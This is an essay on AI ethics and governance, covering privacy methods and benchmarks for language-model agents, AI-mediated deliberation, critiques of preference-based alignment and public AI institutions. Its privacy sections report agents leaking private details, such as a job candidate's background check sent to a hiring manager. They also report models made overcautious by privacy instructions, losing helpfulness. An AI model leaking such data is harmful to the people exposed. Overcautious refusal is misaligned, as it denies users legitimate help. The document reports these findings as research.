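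A simpler method is to tell the model to consider each item before it answers, but this made some models too cautious. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, the instruction cut the leakage rate of a small Mistral model from 47.9% to 28.8% on PrivacyLens, a test of AI assistants. The model's helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale of 0 to 3, as rated by another model. After training with the keyword score, its leakage rate was 31.1% and its helpfulness was 1.84.

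*It Takes Two* (2026) objects that a single score mixes the demand to share what the task needs with the demand to withhold the rest. In the paper's method, the model first writes down why each item does or does not belong in the answer. One copy of the model is then given the reasons for sharing and another the reasons for withholding, and both act as teachers. The model learns to prefer words to which both teachers give a high probability. If one teacher gives a word a probability of 50% and the other 2%, the combined weight is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, whereas a word that both put at 20% gets a weight of 0.2.

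The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, show how much each method helped:

| Training | Withheld every restricted item | Included every required item | Did both | Leaked on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 68% | 23% | 47% |
| Keyword score | 74% | 61% | 43% | 40% |
| Two teachers | 84% | 62% | 53% | 36% |

Both methods clearly improved the model's behaviour. But even with the better one, the model failed on almost half of the scenarios, although these came from the same synthetic dataset as the training examples.

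The keyword score also misses paraphrases. A model that writes "her marriage is ending" instead of "divorce" reveals the same thing without a penalty. And GPT-4 decided what was private, without input from Ana or anyone like her. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, therefore asked 599 people to judge pairs of answers, say what each one leaked or left out, and explain their choice. A language model then used these judgements as a guide for scoring new answers during training. Before this training, 19% of a small Nemotron model's answers neither leaked nor omitted anything important. The share rose to 33% afterwards, compared with 22% when the model was trained with the keyword score.

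People agreed in only 78% of comparisons on whether an answer leaked private information, so some apparent errors may reflect disagreement about the norms. Larger models did better without special training. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.5% of cases and gave a satisfactory answer in 71%. Tamber and colleagues had kept only scenarios in which at least one model leaked, so these figures do not measure how often people encounter leaks in ordinary use.

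### Agents with memories and tools

An assistant that remembers its user has more to reveal each time it writes a message. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes the results of CIMemories, a test in which a fact may be appropriate to share for one task but not for another. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. The model revealed different things on different runs, so one run without violations is weak evidence about the next. Instructions to protect privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing. The two-teacher method looks more promising. In a version of this test with a small Qwen model, it kept violations below 5% after 48 tasks, while the untrained model reached about 26%.

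*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a personnel officer asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check. On a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Both agents completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a high completion rate did not ensure discretion.

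These rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions likely to make an agent disclose too much, such as a request for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The comparisons between agents are more useful. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, which suggests that leaking depends on the software around a model as well as on its training.

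The agents leaked 17% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They seem to have learned that certain types of information are secret, but not how to judge who should receive the rest. Nissenbaum had criticised this sorting of information into sensitive and harmless types.

A check outside the model can preserve more of her theory. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker describes each proposed flow of information by all five parameters, decides whether it is appropriate and gives a reason before the agent writes its message. It reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33% to 8%. In a harder version, where an agent built on OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, leakage fell from 28.6% to 16.7%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also checks flows before an agent acts, and reduced failures by 53 to 80%, but made the agent somewhat less useful.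 Such checks may be worth keeping even for a well-trained model, because later training can undo what it learned about privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained to be more helpful may bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Who decides which flows are appropriate

*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine earlier projects that applied contextual integrity to language models. Eight treated privacy as preventing leaks, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law, which are the definitions Nissenbaum wanted to replace. Law and social norms often differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal, but she may reasonably feel that it violates her privacy.

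*AgentCIScope* is more careful, but it has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues took their rules from seven privacy laws and kept an item only if three "personas" agreed that sharing it would be wrong. The personas were all the same language model, instructed to take a strict, moderate or relaxed attitude to privacy. Their agreement makes the test clear-cut, but it can't establish what Ana and her colleagues expect of each other.

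None of the training methods or tests described here includes Nissenbaum's comparison of old and new practices. The tests can show whether an assistant tells the manager about Ana's back, but not whether her employer should be allowed to give her an assistant that reads her calendar. There is still good reason to build them, because the assistant has to answer the manager today, whatever philosophers and lawmakers eventually decide. But the methods and tests make an assistant better at following norms that somebody else has chosen, and a company's assistant could pass every test while the company collects more data than before.

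Agents may also make the norms themselves harder to identify. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one instruction can set off actions in several settings at once. If Ana's employer also runs her health insurance, an assistant that sorts out a bill deals with a workplace and a healthcare provider in the same message. The paper also reports that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity.

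The theory has had less influence on law than on research. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* observes that it has become a dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, while privacy laws in the American states still rely mostly on notice and choice, the arrangement Nissenbaum first objected to. Researchers have also built a good deal of software from her theory.

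### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, mediates political discussion by using language models to write a statement that a group of people with different opinions can endorse. The name is odd, because Habermas wanted to keep technical reasoning out of matters that people should settle by talking. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the machine as an answer to a problem from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that it is hard to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion. An election has mass participation and equal influence but lacks careful discussion, while a citizens' assembly is difficult to expand to a whole country.

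Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote, and converts its predictions into five rankings, one for each person.

The machine combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time and selects a draft that would beat each of the others. The food charity's algorithm used the Borda count instead. In the example with the pantry, the shelter and the youth club, the pantry would have won under the Schulze method, because three of the five models ranked it above both alternatives. The method uses only the order of people's preferences, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. An earlier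 version of the system compared the strength of preferences.

The participants then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts, which they also rank. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revised draft. The procedure takes about 15 minutes for each question.

### Results against human mediators

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The human mediators took several minutes to write a statement, while the machine took seconds. Statements the machine revised in response to criticism won more approval than its first drafts, and the groups ended less divided than they began. Results were similar in a representative sample of the British population.

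When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election, which chose among drafts, contributed most to the machine's success. The first statements gave the majority and the minority weight in proportion to their numbers, but those revised after the round of criticism gave the minority more than its share. This might reassure people who fear that a search for agreement silences dissent.

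A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were participants given the job, not professional facilitators. The advantage in speed is much larger. A mediator that works in seconds could serve thousands of groups, though Tessler and colleagues describe further research they think is needed before public bodies rely on it.

### Agreement and deliberation

For Habermas, people deliberate when they give each other reasons, question them and are prepared to change their minds for a better argument. The machine's second model predicts only whether a person will endorse a text. Two of the five people might accept the statement "Sixteen-year-olds should first vote in local elections" without learning that one of them sees it as a step towards full voting rights and the other hopes the change will go no further.

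*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a more precise version of this objection by Volpe, who argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, discussion presupposes consensus, and organisers should not steer people towards it. *Democratic AI is Possible* is more favourable, because writing criticisms encourages people to think beyond their first reaction. But it calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation in which participants never interact directly.

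Tessler and colleagues can answer part of this. They leave live conversation out of the machine's task and suggest that other software or human moderators could handle it. Their participants also changed their opinions, so the exercise did more than find a vague sentence. It would help to test whether participants can explain their opponents' reasons afterwards, since a rise in agreement alone cannot show this.

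Tessler and colleagues open their paper with an example of what a slower process can achieve. In the United States, patients, doctors and advocates debated how to allocate donated kidneys, and their debate led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years, much of it probably wasted, and people died while they waited for a transplant. But the participants had to work out together how to treat older patients and urgent cases, and a machine that predicts their votes would not have done this.

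*Habermolt* (2026) notes that people who use an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many can take part. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would solve the problem of scale, but people would no longer do the deliberating themselves, which is the part of the process Habermas valued most.

### What a preference leaves out

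The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually see two of them and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to fit the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If 60% choose A, the scores differ by about 0.41. This difference doesn't record the raters' reasons, and it is the same whether everyone found the choice difficult or a firm majority disagreed with an equally firm minority.

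*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) calls the theory behind this practice "preferentist". Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. For a preferentist, this means that a system should satisfy its user's preferences as far as possible, or the combined preferences of its users if it has many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a ranking of preferences does not show why someone values a thing, and that some values may have no common scale. The theory also has no means of telling acceptable preferences from malicious ones.

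They recommend holding an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. An AI tutor, for example, should help a pupil understand the homework even if the pupil would rather copy the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form many of their preferences while they use a system. A companion chatbot that makes its user want more and more of its company would then be satisfying a preference it helped create.

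Developers can reply that ratings only measure quality, and that they can hire experts or ask raters to consider long-term effects. This answers some of the criticism, but somebody has then already decided what a good answer is before the rating begins. The critics' position is also mostly conceptual so far. Neither work has produced a trained model that follows negotiated standards and outperforms an ordinary one.

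The privacy experiments provide some indirect evidence that developers lose something useful when they reduce a judgement to a choice. Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of using people's judgements. One was a conventional reward model, which learned from people's choices and their labels for leaks. The other had access to their written explanations when it scored new answers. All three of the small models they trained gave satisfactory answers more often with the second method. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 28%, compared with 18% with the reward model. The comparison does not isolate the value of the explanations, because the second method also had judgements about the specific scenario and about what an answer had left out.

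### The moral graph

*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) presents a way to collect values instead of preferences. A chatbot asks a person how an AI system should handle a difficult situation, then asks what the person would pay attention to when making such a choice. It summarises the answer on a "values card". Other participants see pairs of cards and judge whether one is wiser than the other for that situation. Each result is recorded as a link (situation, card 1, card 2), where card 2 is the wiser one, and these links together form the "moral graph".

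For the teenager who wants to leave her parents' religion, one card might recommend attention to what her parents expect, a second to the beliefs she still holds when nobody is pressing her, and a third to whom she can rely on if the family quarrels. If most participants judge the third card wiser than the second, and the second wiser than the first, a model should start by asking about her safety and support. The order might be different for a woman of forty, because the links apply only to the situation in which people made them.

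Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience often rose in the graph, although the researchers had not named any experts in advance.

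These figures are impressive for such topics, but they measure satisfaction with a procedure. The researchers tested how to collect and reconcile values, and left training a model to later work. A developer who trains a model on the graph will probably have to turn it into scores, and may lose the reasons again. The chatbot also influences the result somewhat because it words the cards, and people may call a card wiser when it is just vaguer.

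### Tang's proposals from the ethics of care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants to judge AI by how it affects relationships between people, and not only by how well it serves each of them. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green (2025) draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into phases that begin with noticing a need and include finding out how the person responds to the help. They derive six principles for AI: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis.

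Some of these could become requirements. Responsiveness might mean that Ana's assistant asks her whether it disclosed too much, and changes its behaviour if she says yes. Solidarity is harder to specify, and two engineers could easily build opposite systems while both trying to implement it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as a complement to existing methods, which it describes as indispensable for technical safeguards.

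Tang's main evidence is a public consultation in Taiwan about scam advertisements that impersonated real people. In a talk, Tang (2026) reported that 85% of the participants endorsed the core recommendations and the rest could live with them. Such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice, but also describes the recommendations as concrete enough to enforce, and enforcement may well have caused most of the fall. The case also does not test the six principles, since Tang says they grew out of the questions it raised. It is good evidence for consulting the public, but nobody has yet shown that a language model trained on an ethics of care behaves better than one trained in the usual way.

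### Standards that companies write for their models

To shape a model's character, OpenAI now supplements people's ratings with its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so with its constitution. Under both documents, the model should refuse some requests however much a user wants the answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should also consider people's long-term wellbeing in addition to their immediate wishes, which is close to the concern in *Constructive Alignment*.

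The content of these documents is much like the standards for a social role that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but the way they are written is quite different. The people affected do not negotiate the documents and can at most advise, as in Collective Constitutional AI. A moral graph would at least let an outsider trace a rule back to the judgements behind it.

The difference matters most when a model's user is not its customer. If Ana's employer pays for her assistant, the employer can adjust how it behaves within limits set by the developer. Even if those limits protect her medical information well, Ana had no part in setting them, and neither the developer nor her employer has to ask her before changing them.

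## Alternative institutions for owning and governing AI

Ana could make demands on her assistant's developer if she were one of its owners, or a citizen of a country that had paid for the model. Critics who believe ownership and funding shape design therefore have to propose institutions as well as machines. A British workforce and a Chilean government tried this in the 1970s and ran into difficulties that persist today.

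### The Lucas Aerospace workers' plan

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft components, and about half of its output went to the military. In 1974 it announced a restructuring that would cut some 5,000 jobs, according to Mc Loughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*. Shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, had formed a committee, known as the Combine, across the company's sites. The stewards accused managers of lobbying for defence orders ahead of civilian work.

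The Combine first wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas, but almost nobody replied. It then asked the company's own workers what they could make with the skills and machines they had. The resulting plan took two years and was published in January 1976. According to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*, it contained over 150 product ideas, plus a survey of the firm's staff and equipment, a market analysis and a step-by-step programme for changing over. The products included heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines and a hybrid power pack for vehicles. The workers also proposed remotely controlled machines for dangerous jobs, which would copy a skilled operator's movements instead of replacing the operator with a robot.

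Managers rejected the plan. MayDay Rooms recounts that the Labour government and the unions could not put enough pressure on the company to reverse the decision. Their support was also half-hearted. *The Lucas Plan*, an introduction to an online collection on the case, explains that union officials attacked the Combine for bypassing official channels, and that the government had sidelined Tony Benn, the minister who had encouraged it. Workers and sympathetic engineers built a few prototypes, including a bus that could run on both roads and railway lines, and some of the Combine's members later set up a centre for alternative technologies. According to the STEPS Centre, the plan influenced participatory design, though in forms "appropriated to the needs of capital".

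The Lucas workers offered an alternative as well as a critique. They had a specification, a workforce and factories, but no right to decide what the factories made, so the plan's commercial case remains untested. Heat pumps and hybrid vehicles became large industries, but only decades later, and a factory cannot stay in business that long without customers.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government had the authority that the Lucas workers lacked. After Salvador Allende became president in 1970, the state took over companies faster than it could find people to run them. Fernando Flores, who later helped design the Coordinator, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes their plan. Factories would send daily figures, such as output and absenteeism, to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters.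 A program would compare each figure with a forecast based on earlier ones. If something looked wrong, the program would alert the factory first, and higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. The designers also planned a computer model of the economy and an operations room where officials could discuss the results.

The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used it to find out which roads were open and where to send the trucks that were still running. By May 1973, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned more than half of the sector's revenue, were part of the system in some form. But the data often arrived too late to act on, the economic model never became reliable, and the operations room remained a prototype. The military coup of September 1973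 ended the project.

In Boston Review, Morozov presents Cybersyn as a system for workers who had become managers. But according to Medina, the engineers who modelled the factories mostly consulted managers and seldom workers. The delay before an alert went to higher levels gave each factory some independence, but the delay was a program setting that a less friendly government could have reduced to zero. The coup makes it impossible to know whether workers would have gained more influence with time.

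### Morozov's other kind of intelligence

Morozov uses Cybersyn as one piece of evidence in his argument about what AI might have become. He starts with the companies, government offices and armed forces that paid for early AI and wanted to process information quickly and by rule. Herbert Simon had tried to build a science of public administration before he turned to AI. Winograd observed in 1987 that the techniques of AI are to the mind "what bureaucracy is to human social interaction". Morozov concludes that researchers mistook one kind of reasoning, finding efficient means to a fixed goal, for the whole of intelligence.

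Morozov finds another kind in an essay by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a Stone Age man out for a stroll who notices a stone that would make a good spearhead. The man had not been looking for one, and only thinks of making a spear when he sees the stone. If he spoils it, he can find another use for it. Morozov calls this open-ended way of discovering purposes in one's surroundings "ecological reason". He thinks asking a machine for it makes no more sense than giving one an inkblot test, since a machine has no life in which the blot could mean anything. But a machine might help people exercise ecological reason.

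Morozov's own example is an app for learning languages. While using one AI service, he wondered whether he could connect it to two others, and ChatGPT wrote the code in an afternoon. The app writes stories full of the words he keeps forgetting and reads them aloud in a synthetic voice. The tools let people explore, but one of the services costs $99 a month. The companies also treat every user as a separate customer, and none has a reason to let learners share stories that others have already paid to generate.

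From this he concludes that a political project has to come before the technology. He contrasts two groups from around 1970. In Latin America, the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky used computer models to work out the costs and consequences of different "styles" of national development so that citizens could choose between them, much as UrbanSim later did for cities. The other group were rebels inspired by Storm, many of them with ties to MIT. They set up a privately funded laboratory for technology without fixed goals, but took no practical steps towards political change. Nicholas Negroponte carried their playfulness into the MIT Media Lab, which corporations and the Pentagon funded, and that playfulness ended up being used to sell gadgets.

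The history shows who wanted early AI, but it is weaker evidence that their wishes fixed what AI could be. Morozov himself points out that language models have no built-in purpose and are well suited to experiment. The contrast between the two groups is also weaker than he suggests, because political backing did not save the Latin American projects. He could reply that their enemies destroyed them, which is true of Chile. But if alternatives need a sympathetic national government that can survive its enemies, few critics will ever be able to build them.

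### The replies in the forum

Boston Review published eight replies to Morozov, and most of their writers worried more about who controls AI than about goal-directed reasoning. In *AI's Walking Dog*, the musician Brian Eno compares AI with social media, which became hostile because its aim was to "maximize engagement". In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) see nothing wrong with solving problems and want AI systems that people can trust to solve them. They propose that democratic governments and civil society develop models as a public good, to counterbalance AI companies. These models would be open to inspection and subject to the public will. This is the basic case for public AI, meaning models or computing capacity that public bodies fund, own or govern for public purposes.

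In *Machines of Caring Grace*, Winograd is less hopeful about governments, warning that state control may be no improvement, given what many states are like. He also thinks Morozov's choice between efficiency and play leaves out care. The problem with an official who says "I understand your concern, but the rules say..." is a lack of care rather than of playfulness. Winograd wants systems that support people's concern for one another, and asks what political project could bring them about today.

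Tang drew a different lesson from the history in her reply, *The Real Legacy of Cybernetics*, which points out that the American military funded much of the early work on personal computing and the internet. When protest against the Vietnam War led Congress to restrict such funding, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the programme, warned that corporate monopolies would take over. On this account, breaking completely with powerful funders can let worse ones replace them. Tang also praises India's public digital infrastructure, which has brought services to more than a hundred million farmers. Morozov answered that it mainly serves Indian capitalists who would rather not pay Silicon Valley companies.

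The most specific proposal for an institution is in *The Plot Against Finance*, where the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. takes up the law professor Saule Omarova's plan for a National Investment Authority, which would invest public money in public projects and take stakes in failing firms. He would also stop pension funds from investing in venture capital. In *AI's Missing Others*, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, object that many "public AI" schemes either serve defence or make small adjustments to what the industry already does. Because companies define what counts as progress, publicly funded researchers also end up pursuing ever larger models.

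In his response, Morozov said that he wanted a "non-AI project" rather than a more playful or democratic AI. The project would use some of the same technologies to help people develop moral reasoning, political imagination and taste, among other things, as part of a path of development outside capitalism. This clears up a misunderstanding but makes the proposal harder to judge. Schneier and Sanders name models that people can download and test, whereas Morozov does not describe a first project that a sympathetic government could fund.

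### Planning or experiment

Morozov said more about institutions when he criticised a rival plan by Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell. In two essays for the *New Left Review* in 2025, Benanav proposed an economy that pursues several goals instead of profit alone. People would receive credits for consumption. Firms would pay their costs in a separate currency called points, which they could not convert into personal income or save for investment. They would have to apply for investment funds to boards of workers, consumers, technical experts and representatives of the wider society. A public database, the Data Matrix, would help everyone compare the likely social and ecological effects of competing proposals.

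In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Morozov objected that people's values change as they use a technology, so a board cannot direct it from outside. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and teachers and pupils are still working out what now counts as cheating. Even if a board ordered developers to make AI fair, private and energy-efficient, people could still feel that someone had designed it without consulting them. He preferred many experiments run by cities, cooperatives and movements. A city could train models on its public documents for use in schools and clinics, under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists could build models for endangered languages.

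Benanav replied in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that somebody has to pay for all this. A school can try out existing tools within its ordinary budget. But if it proposes a district-wide AI system costing 20 to 30 million points, and the education sector has 100 million a year to invest, other projects will have to wait. Morozov does not explain who should decide which ones. Benanav also denied that his boards would settle society's values in advance. They would choose between rival projects, and people would revise their values as they saw the results.

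Some of Benanav's scepticism has dated quickly. He wrote that companies kept announcing agents without delivering them, but agents now complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their progress strengthens his argument about scarcity, however, because the more useful AI becomes, the more chips and electricity people will want for it, and the more they will have to give up elsewhere.

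In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov denied ever having treated experiment and collective control as opposites. He had asked for institutions that could try out arrangements "at scale, with real resources". He admitted that Benanav wanted blueprints and had been given a "mood board", but he considered blueprints the wrong priority. In his view, someone who builds a program with a coding agent feels inventive while doing serious work, and capitalism gets the credit. He argued that a socialism that offers people meetings about trade-offs will lose to that experience, however well it designs its boards.

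Leif Weatherby of New York University thought Morozov and Benanav were closer than they realised. In The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*, he says that Morozov's collectively governed systems sound like Benanav's board, only built from below. He also doubts that either man can simply take AI over for new purposes, because machine learning grew out of the same mathematics of optimisation as post-war economics. It finds the best value of a chosen measure, but no calculation can settle how much of one good to give up for another. Capitalist firms, like socialists, can run open-ended experiments. Anthropic let a model run vending machines in its own office and in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and failed to make a profit. Weatherby infers that the logic of the technology points towards replacing chief executives, though The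 Ideas Letter quotes him as answering "Probably not" to whether anyone should do this.

Benanav's argument about money is stronger than Morozov's. Public research computing already works a little like Benanav's system, since committees decide who gets time on a supercomputer and usually ask for less justification when the request is small. But most of those committees consist of scientists, so Morozov's complaint about decisions made without consulting the people they affect applies to them as well. A public funder could address both concerns by setting aside part of its budget for small projects with no stated purpose and giving future users a vote when one of these projects asks for a large sum.

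### Redirecting research by policy

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu wants to change the direction of AI without replacing capitalism. In *Redesigning AI*, a 2021 Boston Review forum to which Benanav also contributed, he argues that companies put too much effort into automating existing jobs and too little into creating new tasks for people. Some automation is worthwhile because it makes goods much cheaper. But Acemoglu calls self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus "so-so" technology because they replace workers while hardly raising productivity. He would rather see software that helps a teacher adapt lessons to each pupil or lets a nurse do more diagnosis.

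Taxes are one reason firms replace workers with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50. The firm buys the machine, even though the machine uses more resources. Equal tax rates would reverse the decision without officials having to judge which technologies are good.

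Acemoglu also wants governments to fund research on technology that complements workers. He cites renewable energy, where subsidies, regulation and public pressure led companies to invest in wind and solar power, which then became far cheaper. The precedent is encouraging, but officials could measure carbon emissions, and they have no similar way to measure whether an AI system helps workers or replaces them. The same system may do both. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for beginners. An employer can use that improvement to serve customers better or to hire fewer beginners. A research grant doesn't control that choice, so Acemoglu's policy also depends on what workers can negotiate.

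*How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and colleagues, extends the argument from jobs to political power. It objects to the goal of autonomous, general systems that outperform people, because this goal concentrates decisions in an engineering elite and treats intelligence as something a single machine possesses. It calls instead for a plurality of approaches that complement people, let them take part and help different groups cooperate. Its examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy, and it asks funders to move money towards such work. Siddarth later co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic collect the public's principles.

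The paper called the pursuit of general AI both unproductive and dangerous. It was wrong about the pursuit being unproductive, since general-purpose models now do valuable work in programming, mathematics and medicine. Its warning about concentrated power has proved much more accurate, because a handful of companies own the most capable models. A critic who wants to spread that power can no longer argue that these companies are building something useless, and has to offer people a way to share in a technology they want.

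### BLOOM and Apertus

The first large public attempt to do so was BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteer researchers created in 2021 and 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, called BigScience, and French public bodies contributed about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The researchers wanted a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 that outsiders could study. They organised working groups on data, ethics and law, covered 46 human languages, and released the model under a licence that bans certain uses, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Schneier and Sanders describe its data as freely licensed. This overstates the case, because more than a third of the text came from a general crawl of the web.

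BLOOM met its specification, and researchers used it to study how large models work. But companies soon overtook it. Within eight months of its release, Meta had a better model with fewer than half as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). BigScience was a temporary project with no permanent staff or budget to respond.

Switzerland's model has more stable institutional support. In September 2025, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and instructions for reconstructing the training data, and they allow commercial use. The training text covered more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, and about 40% of it was not in English. The developers excluded websites that had opted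 out of AI data collection, even where older copies were available. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had a grant of about 20 million francs and time on a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips.

A rough formula for the computation needed to train a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The developers' own figure is slightly higher. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the totals for commercial models:

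| Model | Released | Developer | Training operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | BigScience | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | OpenAI | about 20 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | Swiss public institutions | 6.7 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | xAI | about 500 |

Training Apertus took roughly 17 times as much computation as training BLOOM. But GPT-4 took about 50 times as much as BLOOM, and Grok 4 about 75 times as much as Apertus, so public developers fell further behind despite great progress. Apertus performed well among models whose developers disclose everything, but never came close to the best commercial models. Its main users are researchers, and organisations that need to know what data a model was trained on or want to run it on their own machines.

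### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, needed far less computing power because it had a more specific goal, which was to quickly transcribe its decades of recordings of native Māori speakers. *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), Karen Hao's article for *MIT Technology Review*, describes how the station asked Māori communities in 2018 to record themselves reading phrases aloud. About 2,500 people signed up, and in ten days they produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The station's first model transcribed the language with 86% accuracy, and by 2024 a later one had reached 92%. A government grant of NZ$13 million over seven years has supported the work.

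The station declined to release the recordings as open data because it feared that foreign companies would use them to sell the language back to its speakers. It also turned down offers to buy them. Its *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, treats the station as the data's caretaker rather than its owner. Users must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Schneier and Sanders treat openness as a reason to trust a model, but when a small community shares its data openly, the richest users can gain the most.

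Te Hiku's developers kept control of their own recordings and built tools their community uses. But they could not stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere, because a licence binds only those who ask for permission. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of audio that it had classified as Māori, over four times as much as the community had recorded. Te Hiku's developers objected that nobody had asked Māori for the audio.

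Te Hiku is close to the project for endangered languages that Morozov imagined, and it fits his claim about politics better than he might expect, because a political movement did come first. New Zealand has Māori radio stations such as Te Hiku because activists spent years campaigning and going to court for the language, which became official in 1987. But their movement was for a language, not for a different economic system, and Te Hiku built its models in a capitalist country, partly with a government grant and on Nvidia chips.

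### Public computing programmes

Governments have begun to spend much larger sums, mostly on computing capacity. India's programme, with a budget of more than $1 billion, offers researchers and start-ups over 38,000 chips for less than a dollar an hour each. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource has given several hundred research teams access to computers and models since 2024. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and has since enlarged the plan. Private consortia are to build and run these centres, with public money covering only part of the cost.

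The criticism by Myers West and Kak applies to much of this. A government that buys chips for start-ups makes it cheaper to enter the industry, but it also enriches Nvidia, and the start-ups can build whatever investors want. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the non-profit Allen Institute for AI $152 million for fully open scientific models, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia. The models will be useful to scientists who could not otherwise inspect one, but a programme that relies on the largest chipmaker is unlikely to put much effort into using fewer chips.

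A 2025 California act provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium would have seats for labour organisations and consumer advocates as well as universities, so it resembles one of Benanav's boards more than any of the larger programmes do. The act set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the design, but it made even the planning depend on a separate decision to fund it.

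### Whether public AI has to catch up

The obvious objection to all these institutions is that they cannot afford to compete. Ongweso counted $106 billion of capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2024, and the four have greatly increased it since. Schneier and Sanders want public models to counterbalance corporate ones, but a model that few people use cannot put much pressure on a company. Public bodies also pay engineers less and take longer to approve purchases, while a language model can fall behind in months.

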